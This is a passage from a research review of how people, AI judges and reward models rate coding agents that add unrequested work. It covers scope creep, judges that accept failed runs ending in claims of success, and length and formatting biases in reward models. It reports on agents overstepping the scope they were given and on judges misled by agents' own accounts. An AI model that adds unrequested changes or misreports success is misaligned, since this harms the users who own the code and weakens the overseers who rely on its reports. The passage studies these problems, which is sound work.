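AI judges in the same test seemed to penalize overstepping less than people did. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for understandability and 4.60 for competence, though it acted at the depth the user wanted only 52.4% of the time. Across test runs, their overall trust scores correlated at 0.70 with work quality but only 0.23 with respect for the user's preferred depth. The AI judges read logs of real agents while the people read prepared scenarios, so the two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who replaced human raters with such judges could lose much of the penalty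 for acting without permission.

### Unrequested help that people welcome

Participants in the same study accepted a lot of unrequested work when it didn't get in their way. In one scenario, an agent could write up the user's work history for a future job application. Doing this immediately would use up an AI allowance that the user needed for an application due that day, but the agent could instead do it overnight, after the allowance renewed.

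Across three scenarios of this kind, participants accepted help 26.7% of the time when it was correct but competed with the user's current task, and 97.8% of the time when it was done overnight, even though it would need corrections in the morning. When Oh and colleagues also offered immediate help that delayed nothing and took only ten minutes to review, 64.4% still preferred overnight help. One participant who preferred immediate help wanted to be able to correct the agent if it went in the wrong direction.

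These people did not object to extra work in itself. By the same reasoning, the programmer with the date bug might welcome four new tests in a separate proposal the next morning but be annoyed to find them in an urgent fix. This is a guess, because the study didn't test code patches.

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a smart-glasses assistant that offers unrequested information, such as bus times and price comparisons. Twenty people who had helped collect data for the project rated the assistant's help in situations recorded with the prototype. About 85% were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life, and 75% found its content useful. None called it intrusive, although a quarter were neutral on that question.

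ProAgent also scored better than three other systems on timing, usefulness, intrusiveness, satisfaction and willingness to use it. All four systems were proactive, so the study doesn't show that people prefer proactive help to help on request. Ninety percent of the participants had never used a proactive assistant, so novelty may have raised the ratings.

Several participants found the other systems intrusive because they offered help too often or at irrelevant moments, for example by reacting to a subway advertisement while the person was looking at a phone. Some wanted price comparisons for expensive products but not for cheap ones. When Yang and colleagues switched off a filter designed to limit interruptions, the system gave nearly twice as many reminders, but its overall score for detecting needs barely changed.

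Participants also disliked being asked whether they wanted help and preferred to get the information directly. This need not contradict the finding that people want agents to ask first, because the actions differ. Adding a calendar entry commits the user to something, whereas showing a bus time leaves nothing to undo, and asking first may take as much of the user's attention as the answer. This explanation fits the HALO annotators' objections, which were mostly that reminders offered too little and executions went too far.

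### Star ratings from users of a coding agent

People who use a coding agent for their own work know what they asked for and usually have a use for the result. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from such people on a web platform for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped, the site invited the user to give it up to five stars. Users did so in only about 5% of sessions. The 1,747 rated sessions averaged 4.07 stars.

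The researchers' method, PULSE, also uses the unrated sessions. They trained a model to predict ratings from features of the rated sessions, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to the project. To make the estimates more precise, they used the model's predictions for the unrated sessions, with a correction based on the real ratings. The method can't fully remove the bias that arises if people who leave ratings differ from people who don't.

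In randomized comparisons, users rated Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 above both its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Its lead over GPT-5 was significant even when only the real ratings were counted. Yet GPT-5 did better on six of seven benchmarks for similar work. For writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark, but users rated it about 18% lower.

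One of the features was "scope creep", meaning that the agent had built unrequested features without approval. An AI model looked for evidence of this in the users' messages. In one comparison, it flagged 12.1% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.0% with GPT-5. In the other, it flagged 12.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4, which users preferred in both comparisons, was flagged slightly more often each time, but neither difference was statistically significant.

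The flags do not show that users like scope creep. They depend on what users wrote, so they miss any addition that nobody noticed or mentioned. Users of Claude Sonnet 4 also sent more messages than users of GPT-5 (19.2 on average against 13.5), which gave them more opportunities to complain. The AI model also flagged unfinished work more often for Claude Sonnet 4 (45.9% against 34.6%). Users are unlikely to prefer unfinished work, so the flags may partly measure how much users wrote.

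These percentages suggest that scope creep is a less common complaint than incomplete work, as the Qwen Team found among Alibaba's engineers. They don't show how many stars an unrequested feature adds to or takes off a rating. Chen and colleagues found that code pushes and the tone of messages were the best predictors of ratings, but that no single one predicted them fully.

In another test, some users had a version of the agent that made a task list for complex jobs and showed its progress. This version raised ratings by about 3%. The increase is consistent with the experiments on visible effort, but planning may also have changed how the agent worked.

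Users can also get more done with an agent but still prefer a tool that takes less initiative. In the study by Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, students completed more tasks with an agent than with GitHub Copilot. However, RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* reports that 60% of participants said they would continue to prefer Copilot for everyday work. Some found the agent's changes hidden or hard to control. Familiarity with Copilot could also explain the preference.

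### What happens when agents' code reaches reviewers

A user who gives patch B five stars as soon as the agent stops does so before most of the work it creates has been done. Much of that work falls to the people who review and maintain the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, tasks and meetings. They estimated the effects of coding assistants and agents by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. Both tools increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of code updates.

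Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, reports that firms wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests after adopting agents. The number of completed tasks did not increase significantly. Review time rose by 49%, and the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

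This could mean that reviewers rejected bloated patches, or that agents made more mistakes. The averages can't separate these explanations, because a request to remove an unwanted helper function and a request to fix a bug both count as changes requested. The average pull request did not become significantly larger, which is evidence against bloat. But unrequested changes could still have replaced useful ones in pull requests of the same size, or programmers could have split large patches into several smaller ones.

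Reviewers may also have become stricter. Pipeline Mag mentions a junior engineer whose employer began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. If other firms did the same, requests for changes could have risen without the code getting worse.

An earlier version of the research was more favorable. Jellyfish, the analytics company that provided the data, described results from 500 companies in which code quality did not seem to be suffering, though firms were not shipping significantly more features. Jellyfish had also found in its own research that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code on average. That comparison may partly reflect which tasks people give to AI, whereas Chen and Stratton followed changes within firms as they adopted the tools.

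### Why an owner might vote differently from a visitor

The best-supported reason is knowledge of the context. In the Proactivity-Gym study, the same participants judged similar conflicts between complete work and the right degree of initiative, and their choices changed sharply depending on what the user had authorized. The HALO message about kitchen sneakers is one example of how this can happen. Arena voters usually write their own requests, so they know what they want, but they rarely have an existing project or recorded permissions that an addition could violate.

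People's answers also depend on how disruptive an interruption would be, at least in written scenarios. Participants who turned down help that competed with their current task accepted similar help if it happened overnight. The evidence on code does not establish a similar effect. Review took longer after firms adopted agents, but Chen and Stratton did not test whether reviewers who spend that extra time come to prefer smaller patches. Developers in Zhu and colleagues' study favored less excess editing, but the question was about ease of review, not overall preference.

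It is still conjecture that people judge work differently because they own it. The HALO annotators and the Proactivity-Gym participants were imagining someone else's situation. OpenHands users had a stake in their projects, but they rated the agent before they had spent time working with its code, and no outsiders rated the same sessions. Differences between these results and crowd votes could also come from the tasks, since requests for new apps leave more for the agent to decide than bug reports do.

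Researchers could use patches A and B to distinguish between these explanations. They could show both patches to the parser's maintainers and to programmers from other projects, and give half of each group the project's rules and a list of the code that calls the function. They could also tell some of the outside programmers that whoever chose a version would have to make the next change to it. If that changed their votes, the expected maintenance work would be the cause. If only the maintainers preferred patch A, even when the outsiders had the same information and expected the same future work, ownership or long experience with the project would be a more likely explanation.

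## What judges do when unrequested work is added

AI judges do not always reward extra work. In *The effort halo*, the software analytics company Faros added unrequested logging and error handling to broken patches, and its AI judge then scored them slightly lower. But other AI judges accept a lot of failed work, apparently because they rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Such a judge could reward an unrequested feature that looks finished but doesn't work, though none of the studies below tests this directly. The comparisons between AI judges and developers cover code completions, edits and chat answers, while most of the other evidence covers agents.

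### Where AI judges and developers disagree

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI judges with developers on three kinds of programming help: completions that an editor offers while someone types, edits to highlighted code, and chat answers to coding requests. Each kind had about 500 cases in which a developer had chosen between two outputs. The judges included general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models trained specifically for judging, and two small reward models. Stronger models have since come out, so the size of the gaps between judges and developers may have changed.

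Many judges changed their choice when the two outputs swapped places. With those cases excluded, the best judge agreed with the developer 68.1% of the time on completions, 67.4% on chat answers and 56.1% on edits, where guessing would give 50%. In a sample of 30 cases of each kind, the majority view of a group of human annotators matched the original developer's choice in 83.3% of completions, 70.0% of chat answers and 66.7% of edits. Some of the judges' disagreement with developers may therefore reflect individual taste.

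To find out what the two groups valued, Mittal and colleagues developed a method called TRACE. They drew up ten qualities for each kind of help, partly by having a language model describe how pairs of outputs differed and partly from engineers' written reasons for their choices. GPT-5.1 then marked which output in each pair was better on each quality. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's choices. In simplified form, it is:

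P(B is chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀)))

Each s is 1 if output B is better on that quality, −1 if output A is better, and 0 if they are equal. Each β measures how strongly that quality is associated with being chosen. Subtracting the developers' β from a judge's β shows how much more or less weight the judge gives the quality than the developers do. Mittal and colleagues counted a difference as real only if the developers' value fell outside the judge's 95% uncertainty range.

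In chat, GPT-5 favored clear, detailed explanations of code more than developers did, with a coefficient 0.355 higher. If developers split evenly between two answers that differed only in their explanations, GPT-5 would choose the better-explained one about 59% of the time. Three other judges had gaps of similar size. Mittal and colleagues say judges prefer longer explanations and people prefer shorter ones, even though the prompt told the judges to ignore length. But they measured how clear and detailed the explanations were, not their word count, so the judges may have been responding to more than length.

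For edits, the difference between judges and developers tended to reverse. Two judges gave less weight than developers to explicit, well-documented code, though a third judge gave it more. Mittal and colleagues suggest that judges mostly check whether an edit makes the requested change correctly and minimally, while developers also treat an edit as a chance to improve the code. If so, a developer might like some of patch B's extras more than an AI judge would.

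Two of the qualities for chat come close to measuring scope. One is whether an answer focuses on the requested change, and its example of failure is a full redesign. The other is whether an answer follows the user's goals, and its example of failure is refactoring everything when the request concerned only the login code. Neither is among the 35 gaps that Mittal and colleagues found between individual judges and developers. This doesn't show that the judges penalized unrequested work, because TRACE would also find no gap if judges and developers liked additions equally. The 500 cases may also be too few to detect a small gap.

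### What judges take on trust

A judge also has to decide whether an agent did what it reports. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 runs by agents using websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three annotators independently labeled each run a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The AI judges read the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions but saw only the last five screenshots.

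The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. The mix of runs explains only part of this imbalance. Because 57% of the runs had failed, a judge that made both mistakes at the same rate would have a ratio of about 1.3 to one.

Judges did much worse on a subset of 284 runs, most of which annotators had disagreed about. Many of the failures in this subset looked like completed tasks. The best judge was right 69.7% of the time, which is no better than rejecting every run, since about 70% had failed.

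When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agents' thoughts and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5–7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness in its output. They conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, and that this is why judges pass failed runs that end with a claim of success.

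The agent's account is also useful evidence, because it can include details that may not appear in the last few screenshots, such as typed text. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points without the account. Removing only the agent's reasoning and keeping its actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. It is plausible that the closing claims mislead judges, but this is untested because Sun and colleagues did not change those claims while keeping the rest of the record the same.

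For successful runs, the judges also rated how well the agent's actions matched the intent of the task, which is the benchmark's closest measure of scope. Annotators rated these runs as fully or partly aligned, so a judge that always gave the top rating would score 50% on average across the two groups. The best judge, GPT-5.5, scored 58.7%. Most judges gave the top rating almost regardless of the run. If judges of coding agents do the same, they could correctly accept patch B's date fix but also give the patch the top rating for matching the request, despite the rename.

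Judges that have tools to check the work can still be swayed by a false claim about it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed a run first without any outside opinion, then with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. False notes overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the type of task.

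In one example, an agent moved 200 rows of data into a database. A judge confirmed that all the rows were there and scored the run 0.99. When a note was added saying that some requirements remained unmet, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it. Brown and colleagues had a panel of AI models classify such reversals. The panel attributed 67–75% of the two Claude judges' reversals to the judge reaching the right conclusion and then overriding it. The Claude judges were also slightly more likely to change a correct verdict when they took more steps, though harder cases may have required more steps.

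False notes can lead judges to reject correct work as well as accept broken work. On four of the five types of task, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes and the one most like the date parser example, where false reports of success overturned more.

An expert's note has more authority than an agent's summary of its own work. The note had roughly half the effect when Brown and colleagues placed it in the middle of the trajectory instead of in the judge's instructions. In a related test, stating in the note that the agent had made a certain kind of error influenced the judge much more than asking the judge to check for that error. Developers who attach earlier reviews to a patch can therefore reduce the bias by phrasing the reviews as questions.

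A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts also helped. With it, false notes overturned 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But the instruction also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that notes corrected, from 30% to 12%.

Judges may also give higher scores to models from their own family. *Caesar* (2026) compares the web research agent Caesar with other agents, using judges based on Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2. The judges scored answers on novelty, usefulness and surprise, out of 30 points in total. On full-length answers, the Gemini judge favored Gemini's agents by 1.35 points relative to the other judges, and the Claude judge favored Claude's by 0.98. But the GPT-5.2 judge did not favor Caesar, which runs on GPT-5.2. Leaving out that judge raised Caesar's average from 26.96 to 27.27.

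### Why longer work can win without a length bias

In the Caesar experiment, longer answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.47 across all the agents, but this seems to reflect differences between the agents rather than a length bias. Agents that could research a question over many steps wrote longer and better answers than those that did a single round of web searching. Among the multi-step agents alone, the correlation was −0.13, so longer answers scored slightly lower if anything, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

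The same thing could happen with code. Suppose a strong agent writes 60-line patches and fixes 80% of bugs, while a weak agent writes 20-line patches and fixes 40%. If their successes are independent, only the strong agent fixes the bug in 48% of tasks, and only the weak agent does in 8%. A judge that based its choice only on whether the bug was fixed would choose the longer patch in six out of seven of these cases. An analyst who saw only the patch lengths and the judge's choices might conclude that the judge favored long patches.

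The negative correlation doesn't prove that the judges ignored length, because the experiment used only five challenges. Limiting every answer to 450 words is a better test, and Caesar still led under that limit, with 25.13 points to the runner-up's 20.40. The AI judges gave Gemini's research agent 19.66. People favored Caesar over Gemini's agent much less clearly. With length controlled, they preferred Caesar's summaries in 63 of 112 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Controlling for length therefore doesn't ensure that AI judges and people will agree.

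A single model's work can also get longer and better at the same time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, with or without an added appeal to do their best. AI judges preferred the version written after the appeal 76.8% of the time. The appeal made incident reports about 66 words longer, but another AI model also rated their descriptions of the impact as more specific and their proposed actions as more concrete, though that model may itself have had a length bias. For translations, length did not stand out as a factor in the judges' preference, but they still chose the version written after the appeal 61.8% of the time.

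Attempts to remove a test's bias toward longer answers can introduce the opposite bias. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that was built to control for length by making the better answer no longer than the worse one. As a result, choosing the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of pairs. A judge biased toward shorter answers would therefore look more accurate than it is.

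### An experiment that would isolate scope

To find out what judges think of unrequested work, researchers would need to change one part of a patch at a time. Chen and colleagues formalize the two things to look for. A good judge should keep its verdict after an edit that doesn't matter and change it after one that does:

S = P(verdict stays the same | the edit should not change it)

R = P(verdict changes | the edit should change it)

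A judge that gives every output the same verdict has a perfect S but an R of zero, so testing only for consistency can make a useless judge look good. Chen and colleagues measured both for seven AI judges assessing whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits (S) but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that should have mattered (R), such as widening a result from one river basin to all basins. They were even less likely to change their verdicts when an edit made a claim sound more certain.

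Whether an edit should change a judge's answer depends on the question. Adding a README page to patch A should change the answer to "does this stay within the request?" but not to "does this fix the date?" For "which patch is better?", the right answer depends on whether the user would want the page.

For the date parser, the experiment would start with patch A and add one of three things:

- **More words:** longer comments that add no information and leave the program's behavior unchanged.
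- **A working feature:** a new function, which nobody requested, that formats dates for display.
- **A broken feature:** the same function with a fault that appears only in leap years.

The original fix would have to work in every version, and the three additions would have to be equally long. Researchers would run the new function to confirm that it works in one version and fails in the other. Judges would then compare the versions in pairs.

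| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A against patch A with more words | Length | Length bias |
| More words against a working feature | Whether the added material goes beyond the request | Preference for or against unrequested features |
| Working feature against broken feature | Whether the feature works | Whether judges check it |
| Patch A against patch A with a broken feature | A longer patch with a faulty addition | Whether judges reward harmful work |

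The version with more words makes it possible to separate the effects of length and scope, which would be mixed in a comparison of only patch A and the version with a working feature. Suppose judges prefer the wordier version to patch A 55% of the time, the version with a working feature 70% of the time and the version with a broken feature 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these three versions would score 0.20, 0.85 and 0.75 above patch A. Length would then account for 0.20 of the working version's advantage and the feature for the other 0.65. Breaking the feature would lower the score by only about 0.09, so the judges would be rewarding the feature almost as much when it didn't work.

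In this example, a judge who prefers the working feature isn't necessarily wrong, since some users might want it. Preferring the broken feature is much harder to defend, because it gives the user nothing reliable and leaves a fault for someone to find later.

Another version of the experiment would use the same patches but change the request. Judges would compare patch A with the version with the working feature, after a request for either the date fix alone or both the fix and the formatting function. A judge that chose the larger patch equally often after both requests would not be taking scope into account. Oh and colleagues used a similar approach with people, whose choices changed sharply when the user's instructions about approval changed.

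The experiment should also vary the agent's closing summary separately, since the OSReward results suggest that judges may rely on what the agent reports. Half of the judges could see a summary that calls the new function tested and complete, while the other half see one that only lists it. The experiment should include both people and AI judges, with and without the ability to run the code, to show who notices the fault and under what conditions. Edited pairs of this kind can also test reward models and checklists. None of the studies described here makes all of these comparisons for agents' patches, with either people or AI judges.

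### The nearest tests

A study by Faros comes closest to addressing this question. The company uses AI judges to compare coding models for customers, so it is studying its own product. For each task, one model explores the code and writes a weighted checklist of what a correct solution needs. Another model scores each patch against the checklist from 0 to 1, without running the code or knowing which model wrote the patch.

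Faros first looked at how a judge scored failed patches from seven models on 217 programming tasks. Each model's failed patches averaged between 0.68 and 0.87. Patches known to be correct averaged 0.80, according to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, though possibly on different tasks. Among patches that passed none of a task's tests, the highest-scoring model averaged 0.86, even though it solved only 16% of tasks overall. A model that solved 33% scored lower. Faros attributes such scores to an "effort halo", in which the judge gives extra credit to broken code that resembles a thorough engineer's work.

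Models that the judge scored too generously also tended to write more logging (a correlation of 0.71), error handling (0.54) and comments (0.50). These correlations could mean that the judge rewards extras, so Faros then edited the patches to test whether it does.

Adding comments to failed patches lowered their average score by 0.009, and removing the original comments lowered it by 0.006. Comments claiming that a patch was correct and complete raised it by 0.003. None of these effects was distinguishable from zero. This test comes close to comparing a patch with a wordier version of itself, and it shows no sign of a length bias.

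In the next test, Faros had a model add about nine lines of logging, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches. The faulty logic stayed the same, but the average score fell by 0.05. It fell by 0.07 for JavaScript and TypeScript patches and by 0.03 for Go patches, and the drop was larger when the model added more. Scores fell most on checklist items about staying within the intended scope.

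These results are good evidence that the extras did not cause the high scores, despite the correlations. They are weaker evidence about how judges treat patch B. All the edited patches were already broken, and added logging is less likely to appeal to a judge than a new feature that a user might like. The judge also had checklist items about scope. A judge that is asked only which patch is better might react differently, especially if its instructions reserve the top scores for comprehensive work, as the helpfulness scale in Argilla's library does.

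Faros concludes by elimination that the judge responds to the overall organization of the code. As further evidence, it compares failed patches that the same model wrote using different harnesses (the software that lets a model work as a coding agent). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failed patches averaged 0.68 with one harness and 0.47 with another. Faros says this comparison holds the model's ability constant. But a harness can also change which tasks a model fails and how close it comes to solving them, so the difference may not be purely stylistic.

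According to Faros, the bias matters most when a developer averages scores over many tasks to rank models. It has much less effect on choosing the best of several patches for one task, because a model's style raises or lowers the scores of its good and bad patches alike. If that is right, the bias should also affect preference pairs less when the same model wrote both patches.

Oded Avraham's *All that glitters* describes an AI judge used at AI21 Labs, another AI company, to evaluate coding agents' patches on SWE-bench. The judge clearly favored patches that resembled the benchmark's reference solutions, which are minimal, clean and focused, over less polished patches that worked. The researchers first suspected that the model had seen the reference solutions during training, but the preference persisted on newer tasks that it could not have seen.

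More detailed instructions that put correctness and completeness ahead of minimality and style largely corrected the judge's bias. With the original instructions, the judge might choose patch A even if the request required fixing a second function and only patch B fixed it. In the similar Rule 30 example, the ordinary AI judge chose the simpler program even though it was wrong. But stressing completeness could create the opposite problem if the judge takes completeness to include work that nobody requested.

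Faros and Avraham both give reasons to doubt that AI judges generally favor larger patches, but neither tested how judges treat a plausible-looking new feature that doesn't work. Related evidence is mixed. In OSReward, judges often accepted failed runs that ended with a claim of success, whereas claims of correctness in code comments had almost no effect on Faros's judge. This may be because Faros's judge had a checklist and could read all the changed code, while the judges in OSReward saw only the last few screenshots and the agent's account of the rest of the run.

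## What reward models learn from these preferences

A reward model can learn to score larger work higher even if nobody who labeled its training data cared about size. This happens when better work in the data also tends to be larger and the model can't observe some part of quality. But several recent reward models penalize long answers, and one gave its highest score to a one-word reply. Most of the evidence concerns text answers, though a few studies cover code and one benchmark covers agents' trajectories.

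### How extent gets into the score

Reward models usually score a patch without running it. Like a rater who can see patch B's four tests but not whether they work, a reward model has to estimate quality from the text. The number of tests is a reasonable signal if most patches with tests in its training data were good.

We can derive how much weight this guess receives. Let q be a patch's quality and e its visible extent, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation in the training data. Suppose raters choose on q alone. The reward model measures e exactly but measures quality imperfectly, as m = q + noise, where the noise has variance s² and is unrelated to q and e. To predict the raters' choices, the model should score each patch by its best estimate of q, which has the form a·m + b·e.

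The errors in the best estimate must be uncorrelated with both m and e, since any remaining correlation could be used to improve it. This condition gives two equations:

a(1 + s²) + bρ = 1

aρ + b = ρ

Solving them gives the two weights:

a = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + s²)

b = ρs²/(1 − ρ² + s²)

If quality is measured without error (s² = 0), extent gets no weight. Otherwise, extent gets a positive weight whenever larger patches in the data tend to be better. With ρ = 0.5 and s² = 0.75, the weight on measured quality (a) is 0.5 and the weight on extent (b) is 0.25, so a unit of extent counts half as much as a unit of measured quality. Training with the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks both weights but leaves their ratio almost unchanged.

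The raters in this example gave extent no weight, so a reward model can favor larger patches even when its raters didn't. If raters do prefer greater extent, that preference adds to b, and we can't tell from the finished score how much of b came from each source.

### What selection does with a small weight

Giving extent some weight is reasonable while it predicts quality, but it stops predicting quality once an agent adds tests and documentation to good and bad patches alike. Suppose the score is r = q + 0.5e, where quality q and extent e are now independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of r is √1.25, or about 1.12. If a developer generates 16 patches and keeps the one with the highest score, its score will average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of score corresponds on average to 1/1.12 = 0.89 standard deviations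 of quality and 0.5/1.12 = 0.45 of extent. The chosen patch is therefore, on average, 1.58 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.79 above it in extent, although the added extent has no value. Choosing on quality alone would have yielded a patch averaging 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in quality.

This developer still gets much better patches. The trade-off is worse when the candidates differ little in quality, as they might when one agent makes 16 attempts at a one-line bug. If the standard deviation of q is only 0.3, the highest-scoring patch gains 0.27 in quality and 1.51 in extent. Under the same assumptions, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model shifts average quality and extent in the same proportion. A weaker penalty shifts both further.

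In an experiment with text answers, Shinoda and colleagues used a reward model called FsfairX to rank five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained a Llama 3 model to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. On a separate set of test prompts, the trained model's answers were 20% longer on average than before. They also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4, even after a correction for length, so the model had learned more than just to write longer answers.

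### Where reward models and people disagree

Reward scores tend to rise with the length of an answer, a finding that *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) traces to studies such as Singhal and colleagues (2024). Those studies mostly reported correlations, which don't show whether the longer answers were better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to settling this by editing one feature at a time and asking people to judge the same pairs that the reward models scored.

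The researchers studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, helps cancel out other changes that rewriting introduces. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

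The study tested four reward models, all trained on 80,000 preference pairs from a collection called Skywork. On average, the models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Both chose the version with lists in roughly nine out of ten pairs. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, a rate the study calls miscalibration. This rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

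People could also declare a tie, which the study counts as not choosing the exaggerated version. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so some of the conflict may come from pairs that people considered equal. The edits also didn't always isolate the feature being tested. In one vagueness example, researchers asked how their field had studied clarification questions. People preferred an answer with a few technical claims, while the reward model gave a higher score to one that touched on objectives, data, methods, applications and challenges. The second answer was also a bulleted list, and this formatting may have raised its score.

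Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The models could have learned to favor both features from these imbalances, but the imbalances don't explain the preference for length. On the edited pairs, extra length correlated at 0.67 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.09 with people's, and its correlation with people's choices was about as weak in the training sample. The model may have learned to favor length through other features that tend to accompany it, or from the language model it was built on.

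### A few hundred pairs can be enough

A small part of the training data can bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every answer containing the format they were studying from a preference dataset, then trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers were identical except that one used a list, the model scored the one with the list higher 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. For bold text, the same share of added pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

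Given the size of the dataset, 0.7% is a few hundred pairs. The two answers in each added pair differed only in format, so only format could explain the label. A few hundred ordinary pairs in which raters happened to choose the answer with a list would give a less clear signal about format, because the answers would differ in other ways too. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to a consistent signal, but it doesn't measure how much bias a typical set of human labels contains.

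Zhang and colleagues also found the bias in trained models. Training on one batch of scored answers made lists and bold text more common, and methods that kept generating and scoring new answers during training increased them further. In one test, where the starting model already used a lot of formatting, even the reward model trained without any formatted examples increased it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can change its formatting more easily than the quality of its answers. This corresponds to the case above in which candidates vary more in extent than in quality.

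### Reward models that favor brevity

Newer reward models don't all share the old length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a correct solution (about 170 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (about 180), and a wordier version of the correct one (477). A reward model unaffected by length would pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was short or wordy.

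An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. It apparently couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and chose the longer text. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One from the Allen Institute for AI picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. They consider it an overcorrection because the models sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one.

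Benchmarks may encourage the same tendency. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a way to find shortcuts in text data, reports that length and formatting are signs of a rejected answer in Focus, a subset of RewardBench 2. A reward model could raise its score there by penalizing both, much as a bias toward shorter answers helps on the original RewardBench.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives two small examples closer to the question of scope. Nikulkov trained reward models whose score after each word predicts the final score, which shows where an answer gains or loses points. When the question was the capital of Italy, "Rome" scored higher than both "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", though the added detail is true. When the request was for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, the score fell as the answer continued to an eleventh. These are single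 prompts, chosen to illustrate the method. Still, the training data came from the same Skywork collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues' models used, so a general tendency to score longer answers higher can coexist with a penalty for plainly unnecessary words.

A different scoring method might discourage additions by design. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a model infers the request from the answer alone, and the answer scores higher the more closely the inferred request matches the real one. The paper reports that answers didn't get longer during training, even though results improved on every benchmark. Given patch B, the model might infer that the programmer had asked for validation, tests and a README as well as a date fix, and the patch would score lower for the mismatch. This is only a prediction, because the experiments didn't include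 patches with unrequested features.

### What happens when developers correct a bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed.

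The effect varied widely around the average. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the models had already agreed fairly well with people. When the researchers corrected length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose the longer answer in 45.2% of pairs, still more often than people did. Because the answer with the added feature always loses in the new pairs, training on them could teach a model to penalize length even when the longer answer is better. The researchers mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, which may reduce this risk.

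Simpler corrections run into that problem. Shinoda and colleagues tested several on FsfairX without retraining it. One subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. Another estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that effect, somewhat like style control on Chatbot Arena. Their own method finds the neurons that track length and formatting most closely and holds them at typical values. The table shows how often each version picked the better answer on the RM-Bench benchmark.

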